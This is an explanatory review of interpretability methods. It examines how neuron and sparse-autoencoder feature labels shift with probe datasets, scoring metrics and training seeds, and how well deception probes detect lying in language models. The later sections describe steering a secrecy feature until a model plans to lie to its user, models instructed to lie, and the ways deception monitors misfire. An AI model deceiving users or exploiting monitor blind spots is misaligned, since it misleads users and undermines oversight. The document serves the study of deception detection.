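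This test guards against chance matches, but it cannot detect when the list is missing a better concept. Knauer and colleagues also warn that their selectivity score depends on the list's length, because it measures one concept's share of a neuron's total association with all the concepts on it. Their 24 broad diagnostic categories therefore tended to score higher than their 354 specific diagnoses.

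### The same network with different pictures

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much Network Dissection's labels depend on the *probe dataset*, the labelled pictures used to find them, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They labelled 123 units of a scene-recognition network twice, once with the 19,733 pictures of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 pictures of Pascal, both of which are part of Broden.

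Sixty of the 123 units received very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle". Other labels barely changed; for example, "plant" became "potted plant".

Most of the conflicting label pairs do not seem to be cases where both labels are correct, as they would be for a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a unit's label from one collection on the other, the IoU was usually below the 0.04 cut-off.

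They found the same problem with directions trained to detect a concept. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one direction on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

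Switching collections changes both the pictures and the concept list, so this experiment does not show which matters more. Oikarinen and Weng's test separates the two. When they kept the same list of 20,000 words but replaced pictures like those the classifier was trained on with pictures from Broden, the similarity between labels and class names fell from 0.53 to 0.39.

La Rosa and Gilpin found an even clearer mismatch in a network trained to identify bird species. When they labelled its units with ADE20k, which mostly shows streets and rooms, some of the best-scoring labels were "pool table" (IoU 0.33) and "car" (0.22). A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible label when the pictures are poorly matched to the network's task.

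A unit's label can also depend on who or what marks the pictures. In another comparison, La Rosa and Gilpin kept the pictures and concept names the same but used markings from either humans or an image-segmentation model. For the units' strongest activations, the resulting labels had only 56% of their concepts in common. Many differences were small, such as "CD player" in place of "video player", so the meaning changed less often than this figure suggests.

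### One BERT neuron, four text collections

Language models have the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

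The researchers tested how common this was with 624,712 sentences from four collections. For each randomly chosen neuron, they showed annotators the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most. As controls, they used the top ten sentences for random directions in the model's activation space, and sets of ten sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

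Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of neurons' top sentences but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. However, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns 82% of the time, so finding a clear theme among a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron was special.

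Bau and colleagues had found the opposite in AlexNet, where replacing one layer's units with random combinations of those units cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. The two studies used different tests as well as different networks. In Network Dissection, a unit counts as a detector only if it matches a concept from a fixed list, whereas annotators in the BERT study could name any theme they noticed.

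#### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion geometrically. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The four collections occupy largely separate regions of this space.

Suppose each sentence is a point in two dimensions, and its horizontal position is the neuron's activity. Among Quora questions, those about songs lie at (3, 5) and those about cooking at (1, 5). Among Wikipedia sentences, those about battles lie at (3, −5) and those about rivers at (1, −5). The neuron's top sentences are about songs in one collection and battles in the other, and these two groups share only their horizontal position. Each group has a clear theme because its sentences lie close together, not because the neuron tracks that theme.

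Some of BERT's neurons do carry the same information in all four collections of sentences. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four, so a trend in one collection usually fails to appear in all the others. But 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, which is about one pair in 13 million if the collections were independent.

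*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this problem by taking top examples from The Pile, a large mixture of text collections. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these collections, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text. Ranking examples separately within each collection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would expose such cases.

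### Did image networks contain object detectors?

Researchers can also disagree about a unit when they use the same network and the same pictures. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues reported that image networks contain many "object detectors". They counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed the same kind of object.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared this criterion with several other measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using 721,536 pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly. One unit looked like an excellent butterfly detector by two measures, because 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies and its class selectivity index was 0.92.

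But the set contained 1,241 pictures of Monarch butterflies, so the threshold that gave this result missed 95% of them. Seventy-two of the butterfly pictures did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best balanced detecting butterflies and ignoring everything else. At that threshold, about 99% of the pictures that activated the unit showed something other than a Monarch butterfly.

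Much of this is due to the low base rate. Only 0.17% of the pictures showed monarch butterflies, so a unit that responded to all of them and to 10% of the other pictures would still respond to about 72,000 pictures without a monarch.

Gale and colleagues concluded that the networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admit this depends partly on how strictly one defines the term. They also mention evidence that removing a network's most selective units harms recognition of the corresponding objects more than recognition of others. The butterfly unit probably responds to visual features that are more common in Monarch butterflies than in other things, and a label naming those features might fit it better.

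Different methods can also give a unit different labels. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures that strongly activated each unit, then asked people what the pictures showed. For one unit, people said "dogs". The photograph that activated that unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### Which scores detect a wrong label?

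By 2025, researchers were judging labels with so many scores that their results were hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of these scores into one framework and tested whether each could detect a label that was too narrow or too broad.

One example of the problem uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

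| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of active pictures that fit the label, which is the measure that made the butterfly unit look so good, is the same for "pet" and "animal". (Gale and colleagues call this share precision because they treat the unit as predicting the concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the concept as predicting the unit.) The share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores the right label, "pet", highest.

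To test the scores, Oikarinen and colleagues started with each unit's correct or best available label and a record of which items fit it. In the *missing labels test*, they deleted a random half of the items from this record to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they added random items to double its length, imitating a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every test. The table shows some of the results for real units.

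| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Share of active items that fit the label | 99% | 0% |
| Share of fitting items that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| AUC (using activity to predict the concept) | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
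| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Only the first five of the 18 scores passed. (F1 and AUPRC are two ways to combine the shares in the previous table.) An AUC that instead used the concept to predict the unit's activity also failed, because it fell for only 59% of units in the extra labels test.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in one item in 1,000 and matches a unit perfectly. Doubling the number of items labelled with the concept lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but it halves the IoU. This matters for concept lists because a researcher who uses a score that fails the missing labels test could add "pet" to the list and still label the unit "dog".

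Oikarinen and colleagues also scored correct and incorrect labels for units with a known function. Correlation was best at ranking the correct labels above the incorrect ones, and the scores that had passed both tests generally did better than the rest.

The choice of test items can make even a good score unreliable. A common way to judge free-text labels in language models is to ask another model to predict a unit's activity from its label, then correlate the predicted activity with the actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that when researchers did this in 2023 for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more. The method draws half its test items from those that activate the neuron most. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test, so some of the 1,000 best labels may be too broad.

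A score that passes both tests can still give the wrong answer if the stimulus set is too narrow. If we remove the bear, the monkey and the flamingo from the six pictures, "animal" and "pet" both get an IoU of 1. Yan and colleagues measure a label's stability by repeatedly drawing new random samples from the probe dataset and labelling the unit again, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one. This shows when a label depends on a few particular pictures, but if the dataset contains only dogs and cats, every sample will too.

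## Do sparse autoencoder features keep their labels under harder tests?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is usually easier to name than a single neuron, but the name still comes from comparing some texts with others, and a different comparison can show that it is wrong. Training a second SAE on the same model also produces a different set of features, a problem that neurons don't have.

### How a feature gets its name

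In the version Anthropic used in 2024, training adjusts the SAE to minimize

L = average over tokens of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ]

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of the activations x, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalizes total feature activity relative to error. Many later SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features on each token.

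Researchers then name the features from the texts that activate them most, often with a language model's help. To find features for a particular concept, they often instead run texts with and without the concept through the model and pick the features whose activity differs most. This method also picks out features for anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the concept is deception, and the deceptive texts are all emails while the others are all recipes, features for greetings and signatures will look like deception features.

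### Anthropic's safety features

When Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet for safety-related features, the strongest features on a prompt often concerned its punctuation, syntax or particular words. They therefore looked for features active on several prompts about a topic, and often excluded those also active on "negative" prompts about something else.

They found features for biological weapons, scam emails and "biding time". Some of the features' names are narrower than the texts that activate them. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough not to. The texts that most activated the feature with this name included a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, and a warning that prosecutors may not keep their word.

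To measure specificity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted each label for four features, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. Texts that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. The bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the scores are little evidence of how well the deception features fit their labels. They did not measure how much of a concept each feature covered, because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is hard to generate. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature responded to an encyclopedia sentence about the bridge in several languages.

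The paper's most thorough test of a label was on a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, which ruled out "typo" and "Python bug" as labels. For the safety features, the evidence was mainly steering and the texts that activated them most strongly. For example, when the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the model produced a plan to lie to the user.

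Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety. They thought it unsurprising that a model trained on many stories of betrayal would have features for betrayal, and more important to learn when those features are active. They suggested that a feature for dangerous AI might be active simply because the model is explaining that it is harmless.

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the work on Claude, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, a model with public weights. It reproduced the basic results but had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart. The effects of steering also depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

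### A harder test for reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested contrast-based labels much more severely. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several groups had reported "reasoning features" that are more active on such text than on other text. Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

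1. Specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. No spurious correlation: it is not activated by other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Invariance: it stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording and style but keeps the reasoning.

They first compared reasoning texts with texts from a general web collection, which is the usual contrast. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, a set of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, a set of reasoned answers to questions on many subjects. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activity in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100 as candidates. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium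 to large difference.

The choice of reasoning texts already affected which features ranked highest. In six comparisons on Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for s1K were also in the top 100 for General Inquiry.

#### Injected tokens

For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text, usually three per 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used the one with the largest effect. The table pools results from the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

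| Rise in activity after injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

Ma and colleagues count any candidate with a rise of at least 0.2 as token-driven. By this standard, 45 to 90% of candidates were token-driven across the main configurations, as were 43 to 96% in eight further configurations that used other models or selection scores.

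These figures include many small effects. The comparison was also with unaltered text rather than text with random tokens inserted, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from disrupting the passage. The large effects are stronger evidence, but they were rare in two older Gemma 2 models, at 1 to 8% of candidates. In one Gemma 3 configuration where the researchers compared activity levels, average activity was almost the same for injected text as for real reasoning (550 against 558), but the median was 69 for injected text and 144 for real reasoning. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the activity of many candidates, though often not all of it.

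#### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Among the candidates that did not respond to injected tokens, up to 20 from each configuration went on to another test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, received each feature's top tokens and some of the texts that activated it, and proposed what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of the reasoning texts that should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activity on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

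None of the 248 features tested this way met all three criteria, and Gemini rated 236 of those verdicts as high-confidence. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 and the two Gemma 2 models also failed.

One feature was active on sentences such as "First, I should consider the division itself" and on instructions for assembling a bookshelf in which the writer "first need[s] to determine" which board goes at the bottom. The feature was not active when Gemini rewrote a sum about sharing four bananas without the first-person narration, although the arithmetic was still there. Gemini described the feature as detecting a first-person style of planning. If that concept had been available from the start, "reasoning" would probably not have been the best label.

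That feature still responds to something coherent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activate a feature as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, a feature seems to mix several concepts only when people describe it in their own vocabulary.

### Why sparsity favours a cue

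Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They write the model's activations on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size.

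They then assume a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction, so that only the sparsity penalty can cause any loss. Minimizing the squared error plus λ times the total activity moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, or to exactly zero if it is smaller than λ/2.

The cue has a single large coordinate, so it survives with strength a − λ/2. The varied part has k − 1 coordinates with a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), and as k grows, almost all of them fall below λ/2. The theorem limits the energy (the sum of squares) that the SAE recovers from the varied part, on average, to

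b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue and the varied part start with the same average energy. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's energy, whatever k is. It keeps about 50% of the varied part's energy if that part extends over 4 directions, 1.2% if it extends over 100, and less than 0.001% if it extends over 400.

This result assumes that every piece of reasoning uses all the directions a little. If each piece used only one of the 100 directions at full strength, the SAE would keep 64% of that energy as well. There might then be separate features for splitting a problem into cases, checking an answer and so on, but none for reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn. Anything the SAE discards is still present in the model. Templeton and colleagues'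 SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations, which may leave up to 35% outside every feature they named.

### Was the test too strict?

The definition is demanding, but it matches what most readers would take "reasoning feature" to mean. A bigger concern is that the test searches for failures instead of measuring how often they occur. Few detectors would pass if a skilled person could see what activates them and design inputs to fool them, as researchers did when they evolved pictures to excite face neurons. Running the same procedure on features with uncontroversial labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would show how often a good label fails the test.

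Some of the counterexamples also depend on what counts as reasoning. Working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes is arguably practical reasoning, so the feature's activation may have been correct. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. In one original text, the writer considers the state of AI research before answering a question, but the paraphrase includes only the claim that generative AI is advancing rapidly. The banana example is better evidence because its paraphrase keeps every step of the reasoning.

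Another limitation is that the models read reasoning someone else had written, and a model can process a worked solution without solving the problem itself. So the results are strong evidence against naming features by contrasting collections of text, but weaker evidence about whether any feature tracks the model's own problem-solving.

Reasoning could also involve many features at once, which Ma and colleagues do not rule out. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if neither is specific to it. Zhang and colleagues work out when this is possible for SAEs that use a penalty instead of TopK. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so several features are active together only in a smaller region with flat sides. Some group of features can isolate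 a concept exactly if nothing else lies in or at the edge of the region formed by joining the concept's examples with straight lines. This result shows which features could exist, but training may not produce them. Searching through combinations also makes chance matches more likely, as it did with compositional labels for image networks.

Although the labels of reasoning features failed, other labels may still hold up. The theorem suggests that labels should be most reliable when a concept takes much the same form each time, because the stable cue is then the concept itself. The Golden Gate Bridge is one such concept, and its feature kept responding when the language changed. Scam emails may be an intermediate case because their wording is fairly standard. Deception is more like reasoning, since a lie can take almost any form. The next section examines whether deception detectors respond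 to deception or to what usually accompanies it.

### When a bigger dictionary changes the feature

The tests so far kept the features fixed, but researchers can also use a different SAE on the same model. One result is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, as happened with Claude's San Francisco feature.

In a related problem, *absorption*, a feature still seems to match its label but fails to activate on some inputs that fit it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the total activity is 2. But the SAE can lower this total by adding the L direction to the "lion" feature. That feature alone then reconstructs the word perfectly with an activity of √2, about 1.4, and the L feature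 stays inactive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a broad feature and a narrower one within it, more absorption always lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

A general deception feature could have the same kind of gap. If the dictionary also has a feature for phishing emails, the general feature might not activate on them, and a researcher who tested it only on other lies would not notice.

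Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show how such gaps can appear and then close as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs of different sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. For three of these SAEs, the table shows what share of examples with each prefix activated the feature that best matched "starts with a".

| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
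|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those examples in place of the broad feature. The largest SAE was large enough to include both the narrow features and the broad one. The gap also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features per text, so excessive sparsity may be the main cause.

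### When a new seed changes the feature

An SAE's features also depend on its *random seed*, which sets the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each feature has one direction used to compute its strength from the activations and another used to reconstruct them. For each type of direction, they looked for the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' features. They counted two features as shared only if both matchings paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

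SAEs of Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features, while SAEs of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

A feature that appears in only one SAE can still have a convincing label, so a good label is not evidence that another SAE would find the same feature. One such feature had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it picked out the texts that activated the feature. The matched feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

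Overlap depends on how the SAEs are trained and how their features are matched. SAEs trained with an activity penalty, like Anthropic's, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, but larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses both a loose matching rule and a strict one like Paulo and Belrose's. Shared starting weights can make features look more stable than they are. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that makes separately trained SAEs more alike, and attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights.

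### The case for stable features

Some features recur reliably across SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but most features had matches in almost every SAE or in almost none.

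Removing a set of stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing more of the unstable features roughly compensated for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable features.

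As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this shared region differently. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a flat map with different pairs of axes, and neither pair is the correct one. If deception occupies such a region, the region may be reproducible across SAEs even when no single deception feature is.

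Peng and colleagues go further and argue that models may have a unique set of basic, or atomic, features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. If these features occur in enough different combinations, no other equally economical dictionary can describe the activations exactly. They also prove that a well-trained SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common features first, and that larger SAEs recover more features. Differences between SAEs would then come mostly from the rarer features.

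In experiments by Peng and colleagues, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had matches in all five larger ones. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their features. This is good evidence against the view that features are arbitrary products of training. But the 70% is about 3,000 features, or 2% of those in the largest SAE, and they tend to be the common ones. Peng and colleagues also used only embedding models, and have yet to test the activations inside models that generate text.

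Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features before it had one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. As dictionaries grow, common kinds of lie might therefore get stable features long before the rare kinds that worry safety researchers.

### What is left of "the deception feature"?

Once a developer has chosen an SAE and stopped training it, each feature is a fixed calculation. A monitor that uses one of its features will keep working in the same way, and tests of the feature's label remain valid, even if another seed would have produced different features. Instability across seeds mainly undermines the claim that the model has one internal signal for deception that any good SAE would find.

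To support that stronger claim, a researcher could train several SAEs, look for the feature in each, and test every match on the same near neighbours. The tests are needed because features with similar directions can respond to different examples. In Peng and colleagues' 2,048-feature SAE, the "starts with a" feature points mostly in the same direction as its counterpart in the largest SAE, but it misses most examples that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as".

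## Does a deception feature respond to deception or to what accompanies it?

Before testing a deception feature or probe on near neighbours, researchers have to decide which texts are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. It separates this from simpler kinds of deception using a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect's body shape misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and only this counts as strategic. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

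Intentions are hard to verify, so many studies look for lies instead, meaning statements the model believes are false. This definition includes falsehoods that aren't meant to fool anyone and leaves out true statements that mislead.

Models seldom deceive spontaneously in a laboratory, so researchers usually tell them to lie or give them a character with a motive for lying. The resulting examples of deception therefore also tend to contain false statements, instructions to lie, role-play, villainous characters, high stakes and talk about lying. A unit that responds to any of these could look like a deception detector.

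In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own "ramrod straight" posture, as if it were writing a thriller. When researchers asked it who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

### Two ways to train a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two kinds of contrast. The first uses *instruction pairs*, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team took simple factual statements and inserted each one twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They then trained a linear classifier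 to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

The probe is not shown the last five tokens of each statement, so it might see "The blue whale is the" but not whether the sentence ended in "largest" or "smallest". The two copies of each statement differ only in the instruction, and both instructions ask the model to pretend, so neither false statements nor role-play can distinguish the copies.

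The second probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. These are more like real deception, but the deceptive examples can also differ from the honest ones in the character's motives and statements.

The instruction-pair probe achieved AUCs of 0.96 or higher on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. But it sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned that their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself.

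### Honest texts that trigger the probes

Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on Llama 3.3 70B with eight sets of texts that resemble deception but do not try to fool anyone. In one set, the model sarcastically calls the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown". In another, it plays "Wrong Answers Only" and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. It also speaks as a character with limited knowledge, either a medieval peasant or a visiting alien. In the last three sets, it recites a lie as an actor, paraphrases a lie or translates one into Spanish. All the texts count as honest, so any text a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

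| Honest texts | False positives, instruction-pair probe | False positives, role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| "Wrong Answers Only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | below 36% | below 36% |
| Paraphrase | below 36% | below 36% |
| Translation | below 36% | below 36% |

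The role-play probe had the higher rate throughout. The two probes differed most clearly on the peasant texts, where they gave opposite results even though a developer could call either one a "deception probe".

The recital, paraphrase and translation sets all reuse lies from the role-play scenarios, but only recital triggered the probes nearly every time, so the topic of lying can't be the whole explanation. The probes may respond when the model speaks as a character, which it does in a recital but not in a translation. However, the translations were in Spanish and the paraphrases came with explanatory sentences, either of which could have lowered the average score.

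The low rate for the alien may also be misleading. In the published example, the alien correctly says that the largest country is Russia, so there was no falsehood to detect. A false positive rate also depends on the alarm threshold. If a probe gives sarcasm a high score but real lies a higher one, raising the threshold could reduce false positives without missing the lies. Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

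### Is a character's falsehood a lie?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) would classify the peasant's false statements as lies. It defines a lie as any answer that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it. Its 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. No probe can satisfy both this definition and the one Gupta and colleagues use, so a developer has to choose between them before testing.

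At first, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and the role-play probe's fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

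They then tested whether the probes respond to obedience rather than truth. In one example, the user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys it. The AUCs were 0.17 for the instruction-pair probe and 0.39 for the role-play probe, so both usually scored the false but obedient reply as more honest than the true but disobedient one.

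To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. The probe scored 0.98 on the persona test and 1.00 on tests for obedience, for how likely the model was to give an answer, and for agreement with a character's beliefs. The perfect scores are not surprising, because the training examples were designed to remove these confusions, and other confusions may remain. On Gemma 4, a different probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on the same three tests but scored only 0.17 on the persona test.

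### Is deception one concept inside the model?

A single deception detector can work only if different kinds of deception have something in common inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares deception to discovered attacks in chess. A chess program can play discovered attacks often without any internal part that represents them, because each move could come separately out of its search. Deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour without a shared internal cause.

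Natarajan and colleagues used a taxonomy of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and concealment, to look for shared causes. For each kind, they wrote a pair of honest and dishonest instructions, trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B, and generated a test set with different wording.

The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of the 16 cases, and it beat the generic baseline probe in 12. If the 16 probes were ranked at random, we would expect only 3 top-three finishes. The probes are therefore somewhat specific, but many of them did well on several of the test sets, which suggests that the probes also share a signal.

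The correlations between the probes' scores support this mixed picture. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. A second group, which included bluffs, concealment and overt lies, was more loosely related, at 0.53. The probe for counterfeits formed its own group. This suggests that the model has a few overlapping directions for deception, although the researchers ran this analysis on only one layer of one fairly small model.

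On ten existing test sets, the baseline probe had an average AUC of 0.69, and the best single alternative reached 0.72. Choosing the best specialized probe for each test set raised the average to 0.80. Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score. But when they chose the best probe using half of a test set, it also scored highest on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

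#### Intention or instruction?

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and choice of token. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the facts for 2.5%. They concluded that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject.

But a probe that detected only the instruction would depend on its wording just as much. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this by inserting replies that did not answer the question and so contained no lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

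The label "this instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied" only when the model obeys its instruction. Suppose the model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% of the time under the deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree in (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of cases.

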